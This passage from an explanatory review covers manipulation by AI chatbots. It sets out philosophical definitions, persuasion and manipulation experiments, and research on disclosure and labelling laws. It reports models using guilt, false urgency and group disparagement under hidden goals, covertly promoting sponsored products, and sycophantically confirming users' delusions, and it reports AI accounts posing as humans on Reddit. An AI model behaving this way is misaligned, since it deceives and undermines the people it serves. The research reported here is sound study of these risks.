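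Gorin thinks that manipulation is sometimes not wrong at all. A doctor might frame statistics to help a severely depressed patient make a choice that fits the patient's own considered judgment. Gorin calls this manipulation but sees nothing wrong with it, because the depression prevents the patient from responding properly to reasons, and the patient's own reasons support the choice.

In another of Gorin's examples, a 90-year-old woman wants an expensive treatment that her doctor considers futile. To avoid hurting her, the doctor tells her that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do, and she turns it down. Both doctors use the same technique and act partly out of kindness. But this woman has always wanted every treatment that might extend her life, so her doctor has replaced her aims with his own. Claiming to have acted for someone's own good is a much better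 defence when that person decided what was good for them before anyone tried to influence them.

Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation always reduces a person's autonomy, roughly their ability to run their own life. Susser and colleagues argue that it does, while *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. Irving's case partly supports the reply, since he helps Tonya carry out a decision she made freely.

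An influence can benefit someone while serving someone else's interests. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that prompts someone to stand up because their vital signs suggest a health risk. They think the same prompt may be exploitative manipulation if the agent gives it mainly to meet an insurer's requirements.

A smartwatch's prompt to stand up may do the wearer just as much good whether it was designed for the wearer's health or for an insurer. But if the wearer sprained an ankle, a prompt designed for their health should stop, while one designed for the insurer might continue until they had met the day's target. A wearer who knew about the insurer might also choose to ignore the prompt during dinner. If they had accepted the arrangement in return for a cheaper policy, and could turn the prompts off, it would be closer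 to an ordinary bargain than to manipulation.

### Influence that people ask for

People sometimes ask for influence that would otherwise be objectionable. Theatre audiences pay to have their emotions stirred, and a smoker who wants to quit may ask a friend to nag. It is hard to see what the friend does wrong by nagging, but the accounts disagree about whether it is manipulation. It is on the pressure account, because nagging is pressure even when the smoker has asked for it, but not on Noggle's account, because it moves the smoker's desires closer to what the smoker thinks best.

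However, a request has limits. A smoker who asks a friend to nag them about smoking has not asked the friend to invent a frightening medical result or to nag them about drinking too. The request also does little to justify the nagging if somebody manipulated the smoker into making it.

People must be able to change their minds, but that is difficult to respect when the request was meant to protect them from doing so. During a craving, the smoker will probably tell the friend to stop, though that is when the nagging is supposed to help. The friend could remind the smoker of the request and ask again the next morning. If the smoker still wants the nagging to stop once the craving has passed, the friend should stop.

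Jenkins and colleagues raise a similar problem about the permissions people give AI agents, since the same permission may count for more on one day than on another. Very broad requests are especially risky. Someone who tells an assistant to do whatever it takes to get them fit can't foresee everything a skilled persuader might try, and so hasn't really agreed to all of it.

### Approving afterwards

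Whether people are glad of an influence later is a reasonable test for manipulation if they can still judge the influence independently. If manipulated people feel played when they find out, those who find out and don't mind have perhaps not been manipulated. The test fails when the influence itself produced the approval.

In an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele, which Gorin retells, a dean wants an academic called Beth to work harder and hires psychologists to brainwash her. They give her the values of a devoted scholar and remove whatever was holding her back. If someone later asked Beth whether she was glad to have changed, she would probably say yes, because she would be judging by the values the psychologists gave her.

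Approval is evidence of good guidance only if well-guided people are more likely to approve than manipulated people. Suppose 90% of well-advised pension clients are happy with their adviser after a year, compared with 30% of manipulated clients, most of whom have noticed the charges by then. Learning that a client is happy then triples the odds that they were well advised. But if a manipulative adviser also persuades clients to distrust anyone who criticises the plan, perhaps 90% of them will be happy too. In that case, a client's approval leaves the odds unchanged, so it is not evidence of good advice.

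This problem seems real, because people in the conspiracy experiments trusted AI more after a chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory. People's approval therefore means more when they know how the influence worked and have heard from someone independent. A pension client could learn about the commission, talk to another adviser and then say whether they were still satisfied.

Even this would not help Beth, who could learn everything about the brainwashing and still approve of it. We also can't rely on what she would have wanted beforehand, because good teaching gives people values they didn't have. A teenager who finds opera ridiculous may be grateful ten years later to the teacher who changed their mind. But unlike Beth, who never had the chance to resist, the teenager could listen, argue and remain unconvinced at every stage.

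## How can manipulation by an AI system be defined and measured?

Researchers can define manipulation by an AI system without deciding whether the system has intentions. They can base the definition on the methods in its replies, on what its training rewards, or on whether people would reach the same conclusion with more information and time. To measure manipulation, they count how often a model uses manipulative tactics and separately test how much people's beliefs and choices change. The two measures often give different results, and a model that uses few tactics can influence people about as much as one that uses many.

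Most accounts of manipulation between people refer to the manipulator's intention or lack of care about the other person's reasons. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether AI systems can intend or care about anything. If a company instructs a chatbot to push a product, the company's intention may be enough to meet such a definition. But a model can learn from users' ratings to flatter them, even if nobody intended it. A definition that requires intention might exclude this kind of influence, or make developers wait until philosophers settle whether AI systems can have intentions.

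### Definitions that leave the mind out

One approach is to judge the text a system produces. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) call an output manipulative if it is likely to change what people believe, prefer or do by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to weaken their decision-making. They also distinguish process harm, which lies in the method of influence, from outcome harm, which results from what the person then believes or does.

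Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. A chatbot that invents a deadline to get someone to book a dental check-up causes process harm, even if the check-up saves a tooth. Honest persuasion can also cause outcome harm. In one of El-Sayed and colleagues' examples, good arguments persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, but the child may be allergic to one of the ingredients.

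Developers can apply this definition before they release a model because it doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. But it is hard to apply. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations often mix rational and manipulative persuasion, as when a fitness coach cites the health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body. Evaluators also can't tell from the text alone whether a pension adviser is honest or is giving the same advice for a secret commission.

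In 2023, Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed four tests for manipulation that look beyond the text: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Suppose a companion app answers "good night" with "I'll be lonely without you". For incentive, researchers would ask whether the system gains from changing the user's behaviour, as it would if its training rewarded long conversations. For intent, they would ask whether the system acts as though it were pursuing that reward, for example by using the line mostly on people who respond by staying. For covertness, they would ask whether users understand the reply's purpose, and for harm, whether it leaves them worse off, perhaps short of sleep.

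Carroll and colleagues call a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. The words "as if" let researchers judge its behaviour without deciding what, if anything, it wants. Their definition doesn't require harm, so influence that benefits the user can still be manipulative. To apply it, investigators would need to know how the company trained the system and to see many conversations, while a user usually has only their own. The covertness condition also makes it hard to count open guilt trips as manipulation, and the companion's reply may well be one.

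The philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes that an AI system's statement is deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe under better conditions for judgment, and manipulative if it leads them away from what they would choose under those conditions. Roughly, better conditions mean having the relevant information and enough time to think about it.

Researchers could test experimentally whether a chatbot moves people towards or away from the choice they would make on reflection. Suppose clients are choosing between two pension plans, and 45% choose the Summit plan without advice, while 70% choose it after talking to a chatbot. Other clients read the full terms of both plans, question an independent adviser and wait a week, and 40% of them choose Summit. The chatbot has then moved clients away from the choice they would make on reflection. If 80% of the well-informed clients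 had chosen Summit, the chatbot would have moved clients towards that choice.

This approach can catch a misleading selection of true facts. It also counts an honest mistake as deception if it misleads people. That would be harsh on a human adviser, but Tarsney thinks AI systems should meet stricter standards than people. A more serious problem is that the approach misses the invented dental deadline, because the patient would have chosen the check-up anyway. People may also disagree about which conditions are better, especially when a choice depends more on values than on facts.

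### Google DeepMind's experiment

Most tests so far follow El-Sayed and colleagues' approach, because researchers can look for manipulative tactics in a transcript. The largest, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), measured propensity, which is how often a model uses such tactics, and efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or actions change. The Google DeepMind researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

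Each participant considered a question about public policy, finance or health. In the policy experiments, they rated a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer known risks.

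The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group read cards with one-sided arguments. The other two chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges, without knowing it had a goal, such as winning support for the proposal. The researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics with one of these groups. For the other, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive people or invent information.

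Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus to donate, invest in their chosen funds or try a supplement. The researchers explained at the end that the funds, supplements and charities were fictitious.

The researchers looked for eight tactics:

- making people feel guilty
- exaggerating or inventing dangers
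- blaming or disparaging another group
- undermining trust in people or institutions around the user, such as the news media
- making users doubt their own memory or abilities
- promising rewards that are unlikely to arrive
- pressing people to conform
- creating false urgency or scarcity

An AI judge checked every reply from the policy experiments for these tactics. The table shows its findings, along with percentages calculated from the researchers' counts of what participants did.

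| Public policy experiments | Told to use tactics | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that contained a tactic | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Opponents who changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Others whose support grew substantially | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Agreed to sign a petition for that side | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Agreed to donate to that side | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Gemini used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when the researchers told it to, but there were no statistically significant differences between the two AI groups in what people believed or did. Both groups changed their opinions and signed petitions more often than people who read the cards. The small difference in donations could be due to chance.

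The instruction to use tactics made more difference on other subjects. In the health experiments, 55% of people who initially preferred the other supplement switched when Gemini had this instruction, compared with 41% when it had only the goal. The instruction also significantly increased the share of people whose preference grew stronger, from 50% to 59% in health and from 42% to 49% in finance. The researchers did not count tactics in these experiments, so they can't tell whether the tactics caused the differences. The study is good evidence that a model can influence people without many of these tactics, but it doesn't show that the tactics never work.

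Gemini's advantage over the cards was largest in finance. In health, the version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences. Participants found Gemini repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards. The health cards may also have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews by people who had tried the supplements.

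Results from one country did not reliably predict results in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more willing to act but less likely to become surer of their existing view. A developer that tested its model only on Americans could therefore miss how it affects people in India.

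Conversations in which Gemini appealed to fear or guilt tended to produce less change, while those in which it disparaged a group or cast doubt on outside sources tended to produce more. These correlations were exploratory and uncorrected for the number of tests. Gemini may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting its arguments, so the results don't prove that frightening people backfires.

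### What a count of tactics can miss

A test that counted only tactics would rate the version of Gemini with a hidden goal as more than three times safer, even though it changed about as many minds on policy. That rating would make sense for process harm, since fewer of the model's replies appealed to fear or guilt, but it would be misleading about the model's influence. A test that measured only changes of mind could not separate manipulation from a good argument, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of results "persuasive efficacy" and not manipulative efficacy.

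The score also depends on which tactics are counted. None of the eight tactics covers leaving out important facts, so a pension adviser who conceals the charges could score zero. Both versions of Gemini also hid their goal throughout the conversation. People who define manipulation as hidden influence could object to that secrecy even in replies that used none of the eight tactics.

Borderline replies are hard to classify because deciding whether a reply exaggerates a danger requires knowing how great the danger is. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched human labels only 57% of the time on difficult ones. In a small exercise with difficult examples, experts agreed only slightly with the AI judge, and they agreed with laypeople no more often than chance would predict. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is more trustworthy than either figure alone, because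 the same judge produced both.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared automated tests of manipulation with changes in real people's beliefs. In its PUPPET experiment, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for help with an everyday question, such as whether mental health apps work. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim, which could be harmful or beneficial. For example, a model with a commercial aim might try to convince people that paid tools are better than free ones. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

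The researchers scored every conversation with nine measures adapted from earlier work, including detectors of manipulative tactics and ratings of truthfulness and fairness. Eight had no significant relationship with how much people's beliefs changed. The exception was a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot seemed, and its correlation with belief change was only 0.14. Ordinary drift in people's ratings must explain some of the weakness of these relationships. Shen and colleagues add that detecting tactics is still useful, but it is a different task from predicting their effect.

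The researchers also gave four AI models the transcripts and each person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlations between predicted and actual changes were between 0.38 and 0.46, so the transcripts contained useful information. But the best model's predictions were off by 14 points on average. The average change in people's beliefs was about 16 points, so always predicting no change would have been almost as accurate.

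### When an AI plays the user

Many tests avoid the cost of recruiting people by having a second AI play the user. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare 13 models in 1,000 situations, ranging from emotional support to shopping and career decisions. Each model had a hidden objective and talked for four turns with GPT-4o, which played a person with particular habits and psychological weaknesses. GPT-4o also judged the conversations, scoring 15 manipulative strategies from 0 to 10 and rating how well the simulated person had kept their independent judgment.

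The judge, unlike the simulated user, could read the reasoning each model wrote before replying. This reasoning offers some evidence about intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense, since a model might write down a plan to make the user dependent on it. However, it may not reflect everything that shaped the reply.

DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6 each scored above 30 out of a possible 150, significantly higher than the other nine models. These four were also among the most capable models tested. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about as capable and scored lower, so more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative.

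In these simulations, the higher a model's tactic-based manipulation score, the less independent the simulated users remained, with a correlation of about −0.89. This result is very different from PUPPET's, and there are good reasons to trust it less. The correlation comes from 65 averages, one for each model in each type of situation, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual conversations. The same AI also played the victim and judged both the manipulation and its success, so it may have treated strong manipulation as successful by default.

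The simulated users also seem to react differently from real people. Emotional blackmail had the strongest link with lost independence in CogManip, whereas appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change among DeepMind's human participants. The two studies defined their tactics differently, so these results don't directly contradict each other. But a real person may become annoyed or stop listening when a chatbot tries to make them feel guilty, while an AI playing a vulnerable character may respond as its role calls for.

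Simulated users can affect how often the tested model uses manipulative tactics. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the share of replies containing a tactic rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when the model was told to use them, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it was given only a hidden goal. They think the simulated participants' behaviour probably explains the rise.

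Simulations are still useful for comparing how readily models manipulate under identical conditions, or for testing instructions that would be unethical to try on people. Akbulut and colleagues also simulated conversations in which the model was told only to help the user decide, and found manipulative tactics in just 1.9% of replies. But researchers need real people to find out whether the manipulation works.

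### Persuasion that nobody asked for

All these tests except the last gave at least some models a side to argue for or an objective to pursue, but most people use chatbots that have no such instruction. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, based on questions from Reddit forums about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. In the conversations without an instruction to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one of 40 persuasive techniques.

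The most common technique in the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69% of replies. They count giving a reason as persuasion, but a chatbot that never gave reasons would be a poor guide. They also caution that using a technique doesn't make a message persuasive. Their audit shows how widespread persuasion in the broad sense is, not how often chatbots manipulate people.

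Comparisons within the audit are more informative. Among 372 popular human replies to the same Reddit posts, 63% contained a technique, and people relied more than the models on negative emotions and personal stories. On mental health, the models used encouragement in 53% of replies, compared with about 20% overall. Encouragement may comfort someone in distress, but it could also reinforce a harmful belief. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the share of replies that encouraged users to reflect fell from about 21% to 4%. Such a drop might be a better warning sign than the total number of techniques.

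### Handing over judgment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. They used an automated system designed to protect users' privacy. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic.

The researchers studied disempowerment, which is broader than manipulation. They defined a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, or their value judgments or actions less true to their own values. This can happen without any attempt to influence the person, for example when someone repeatedly asks a chatbot to decide things for them. Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's deepest values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, rating it as none, mild, moderate or severe.

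The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion. In reality distortion, the AI might confirm a delusion or claim to know what someone's partner is secretly thinking. In value judgment distortion, it might tell a user whether they are a good person. In action distortion, it might write every message in a courtship while the user copies and sends them. They also recorded four conditions that could increase the risk: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability.

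To separate guidance from direction, they wrote detailed rules for the classifier. The table summarises several of them.

| What the rules consider | Closer to guidance | Closer to direction |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for taking a job | The user said they value stability | It pays more, though the user never said pay mattered most |
| Moral questions | The AI asks what matters to the user and offers several views | The AI declares who is right |
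| Wording | "What are you considering?" | "You need to..." |
| The user's part | Questions the advice and decides | Keeps asking what to do and accepts each answer |
| Task | Fixing computer code | Writing personal messages without the user's input |

Higher stakes lower the threshold for a more severe rating. Repeated requests for help choosing a car count as mild action distortion, but a single emphatic instruction to obey one's parents and study engineering instead of art can count as moderate. The rules exempt most technical work. A student who submits an AI-written science paper may be cheating, but only submitting an AI-written ethics essay would count as action distortion, and it would be rated mild.

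The distinction about reasons for taking a job is especially useful because it shows whose aims the advice serves. The rules about wording are weaker. "You need to call an ambulance" may be excellent guidance, and gentle questions can lead someone to a conclusion the AI has already chosen. In a related test, the researchers' AI grader sometimes rated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". A developer could improve its score by adding such phrases without giving users any more control.

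Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Signs of severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

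When the AI distorted reality, it usually did so by agreeing too readily with what a user already believed, and seldom by inventing facts. It sometimes answered "CONFIRMED" to stories of surveillance and persecution. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% there were signs that the user had taken an action that didn't reflect their values. Some users had sent messages written by the AI to partners or relatives and regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

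These rates are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chatbot to report regret, and someone with a false belief may never realise it. They also come from one company's users and from an imperfect classifier that processed each conversation in isolation. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was due to changes in the models, the users or who left ratings.

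In that sample, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. They also approved more often than average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They approved much less often than average when they had made a judgment or taken an action that wasn't true to their values, and in those cases they often expressed regret.

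## Does disclosure keep AI influence legitimate?

In experiments, telling people that they are talking to an AI makes it no less persuasive. Telling them what it is trying to achieve can halve its effect. Warning them that it favours the opposing party also makes it less persuasive, even when its information is accurate. Yet most new chatbot disclosure laws deal only with whether the speaker is an AI. People may still have a right to know that, even if it would not change their minds.

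Disclosure can cover four things: that the speaker is an AI, who pays for or controls it, what it is trying to achieve, and which tactics it uses. Some accounts define manipulation as hidden influence, and on those accounts disclosure could turn it into ordinary persuasion.

### An experiment on Reddit

Change My View is a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. In April 2025, its moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over about four months, using accounts that posed as ordinary members. One account claimed to be a rape survivor, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers first used a second AI model to guess the original poster's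 age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers said that they could not have run a realistic test if members had known about the AI, and that a person had checked every comment for harm. According to their draft paper, the AI's comments earned deltas three to six times as often as comments by people. But they had not randomly assigned posts to human and AI commenters, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments provide. After members protested, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

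Users of this forum expect commenters to try to change their minds, so that aim was no secret. The researchers hid that the commenters were AI, who was running them, and that some comments drew on personal profiles. The false identities mattered especially because, while an argument about tax can be equally good whoever makes it, a survivor's story is evidence only if it happened, so an AI label would have removed its value as evidence.

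### That the speaker is an AI

Labels have little effect on arguments of that second kind. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly assigned readers to be told that an expert AI model wrote it, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about the author. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it. The messages moved readers by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Nor did it significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

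The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI, and the researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a plainer label in live conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and conceal that goal. People who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position, and those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat moved 13.1. The researchers could rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

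Few people had overlooked the label, since 98% remembered it afterwards. But they learned little from it, because at least 98% of participants in every group, labelled or not, realised they had talked to an AI. That explanation doesn't account for the result for written messages, where only 31% of readers who saw no label thought an AI was the author. Readers who saw the AI label probably did learn something new, but it didn't affect how they judged the argument.

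Earlier research had given some reason to expect otherwise. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's opinion of a political message doesn't necessarily predict whether it changes their views.

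Labels work better on pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels reduced belief in the claims implied by AI-generated images, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if somebody took it, so labeling the image as AI-generated removes the reason to believe the claim. A label would have done the same for the invented survivor on Reddit.

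The main law on AI labels is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026. As Kovalchuk (2026) explains in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, companies that provide chatbots must now ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI. This duty does not apply where it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Those who use AI to make deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) or to write certain texts on matters of public interest must label them.

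Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The EU changed the deadline for this duty in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the law firm Cuatrecasas summarises in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Newer systems had to comply from 2 August, while those already on the market had until 2 December, which has now passed, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, notes that the delay did not apply to the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI. The maximum fine for failing to add the marks is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

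The United States has no equivalent federal law. Two labelling bills introduced in Congress in 2023 did not pass, as Stanford HAI, a university research institute, notes. Several states have rules of their own:

- **Bots:** California's 2018 law bans people from using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah requires businesses to admit that a chatbot is an AI if a customer clearly asks.
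- **Companion chatbots:** Since January 2026, California has required a notice wherever a reasonable person might mistake the companion for a human. Users known to be children must also get a reminder at least every three hours. New York requires reminders for all users at the same interval.
- **Political messages:** More than twenty states regulate AI in election material, but these laws mostly concern deepfakes and don't cover written conversation.

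### Who pays for it or controls it

Disclosing a sponsor should help people judge whether a recommendation serves them or the advertiser. Whether it does became a more pressing question when OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, the ads were reportedly earning money at a rate of about $100 million a year (*Just Ask for a Table*, 2026).

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the others on average, and someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants who had noticed any bias named the books they thought the system had favoured. The last column shows how many of the named books were sponsored,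 with people who noticed no bias scoring zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average score for spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
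| Chatbot tried to persuade people without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The labels and warning lowered the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval from a 12.5-point drop to a 1-point rise. A 12.5-point drop would have removed about 30% of the chatbot's influence, so disclosure may have helped, but most of the influence remained.

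The chatbot was less persuasive when it concealed its purpose, but fewer people noticed what it was doing. A company worried about its reputation might therefore prefer concealment. OpenAI says it will label advertisements and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, which is closer to listing sponsored books first than to arguing for them. In the experiment, going from listing sponsored books first to arguing for them made a far bigger difference than the labels did.

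Companies may also have a reason to keep labels faint. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a collection of 18,576 human judgments of advertisements in chatbot answers, starts from the concern that a label may make an otherwise smooth advertisement feel intrusive.

Users can partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* tested twelve models instructed to favour sponsored products. The most effective short request users could add cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open models and to zero in two from OpenAI. But users have to suspect a problem before they try this. Software might detect the advertisements for them, and *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) examines whether such detectors still work when a different model writes the advertisement or the style changes.

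Consumer law in the EU and the United States already treats advertising disguised as independent advice as deceptive. Utah also requires mental health chatbots to identify any advertisement in a conversation and disclose its sponsor.

### A warning about political bias

People may also want to know about the politics of the company behind a chatbot. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of such information on 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Participants discussed the misconception for three rounds with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to persuade them of the view most economists hold and not to invent evidence.

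DiGiuseppe and Robison first told some Republican participants that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and some Democrats that it leaned right. In a stronger version, they also truthfully told Republicans about Sam Altman's donation to Joe Biden's campaign, and Democrats about his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning it fell by 0.86, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The milder warning reduced persuasion by 23%. Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, the stronger warning reduced the share who abandoned it completely from 34% to 22%. These participants were still paying attention, since they wrote and argued more.

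Another group read a general caution that AI systems can be biased and that people shouldn't treat them as a final authority. It had no detectable effect. People can't tell from a general caution which way to correct for the bias, but they can from a warning about the other party.

But the chatbot was giving accurate information, so the warning left people with more false beliefs than they would otherwise have had. Members of both parties discounted the same chatbot after opposite warnings, which suggests that its bias mattered less than what people had just read about it. A politician who disliked a chatbot's answers could therefore discredit it without lying, by choosing which fact about the company's head to publicize.

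AI labels can cause a similar problem. In a study described by The Debrief, labels made correct information seem less credible and misinformation more credible. A fall in persuasion is therefore a poor measure of whether disclosure works. A useful disclosure should weaken misleading arguments more than sound ones. To test this, researchers would have to vary both the chatbot's accuracy and the warning.

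### What it is trying to achieve

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Their views moved by 6.3 points, half as far as those of people who saw no disclosure. The estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 policies. People in this group argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier.

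Knowing the chatbot's aim helps people judge how much a strong case from it should count. Suppose an impartial adviser would find a strong case for a policy 60% of the time if the policy were good, and 20% of the time if it were bad. Someone who starts at even odds should become 75% confident that the policy is good after hearing a strong case from this adviser. A campaign's chatbot would present a strong case whether the policy was good or bad, so hearing one from it should leave that person at 50%. People can tell which kind of adviser they are hearing from its instructions, but not from the fact that it is an AI. Facts that people can check still count, so it's reasonable that the chatbot kept some of its influence.

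The disclosure might have had less effect if the chatbot hadn't been told to hide its goal. Such orders are a good reason to distrust a chatbot, and the experiment can't separate the effect of learning about them from the effect of learning the goal itself. In the election experiments in Canada and Poland, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, yet those who opposed its position still moved toward it by around 10 points. People may also start to ignore such disclosures once they have seen many of them.

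On the other hand, the experiment may understate how much disclosure would affect a real campaign. Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas a voter who saw the same notice could close the chat. Few people accept an invitation to talk to a campaign's chatbot, so losing some of them could matter more than persuading the rest less effectively.

Disclosure also made people find the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it. This gives campaigns a reason to hide their aims, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They suggest the EU's rules on political advertising as a model. Under Regulation (EU) 2024/900, political advertisements must carry a label and name their sponsor. If the sponsor used personal data to choose the audience, the advertisement must also explain how. But the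 regulation does not govern AI chatbots.

### Which tactics it is using

Someone who knows a chatbot's aim may still not notice how it is influencing them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that points out manipulative tactics during a conversation. They had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions.

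After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag appeared under any reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on the reply highlighted the phrase, named the tactic and explained the hidden aim it might serve. People with this interface moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, 78% less than the 15.3 points for those without it.

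No company could offer this protection today for an unfamiliar chatbot. The interface had access to the chatbot's own plan, which recorded the tactic behind each reply. When the researchers asked an AI classifier to identify tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human judges little more often than chance, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether false alarms would make people reject honest advice.

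Vaguer warnings about tactics have had much less effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". They trusted the chatbot slightly less than people who saw no banner, but the warning did not statistically significantly reduce how right they felt or increase their willingness to repair the relationship. A small benefit remains possible, since the confidence interval for how right people felt included a reduction of 0.19 standard deviations.

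The warnings about biased writing suggestions also failed, most plausibly because a general warning leaves people to work out when it applies. Someone who reads that a chatbot may flatter its users still has to recognise the flattering sentence, and may assume that only other people fall for it. The interface that worked pointed to a particular phrase. Flattery may also be harder to resist than a bad argument, because there is no claim to refute. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warnings did not make people feel any less understood or cared for.

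### What the laws leave out

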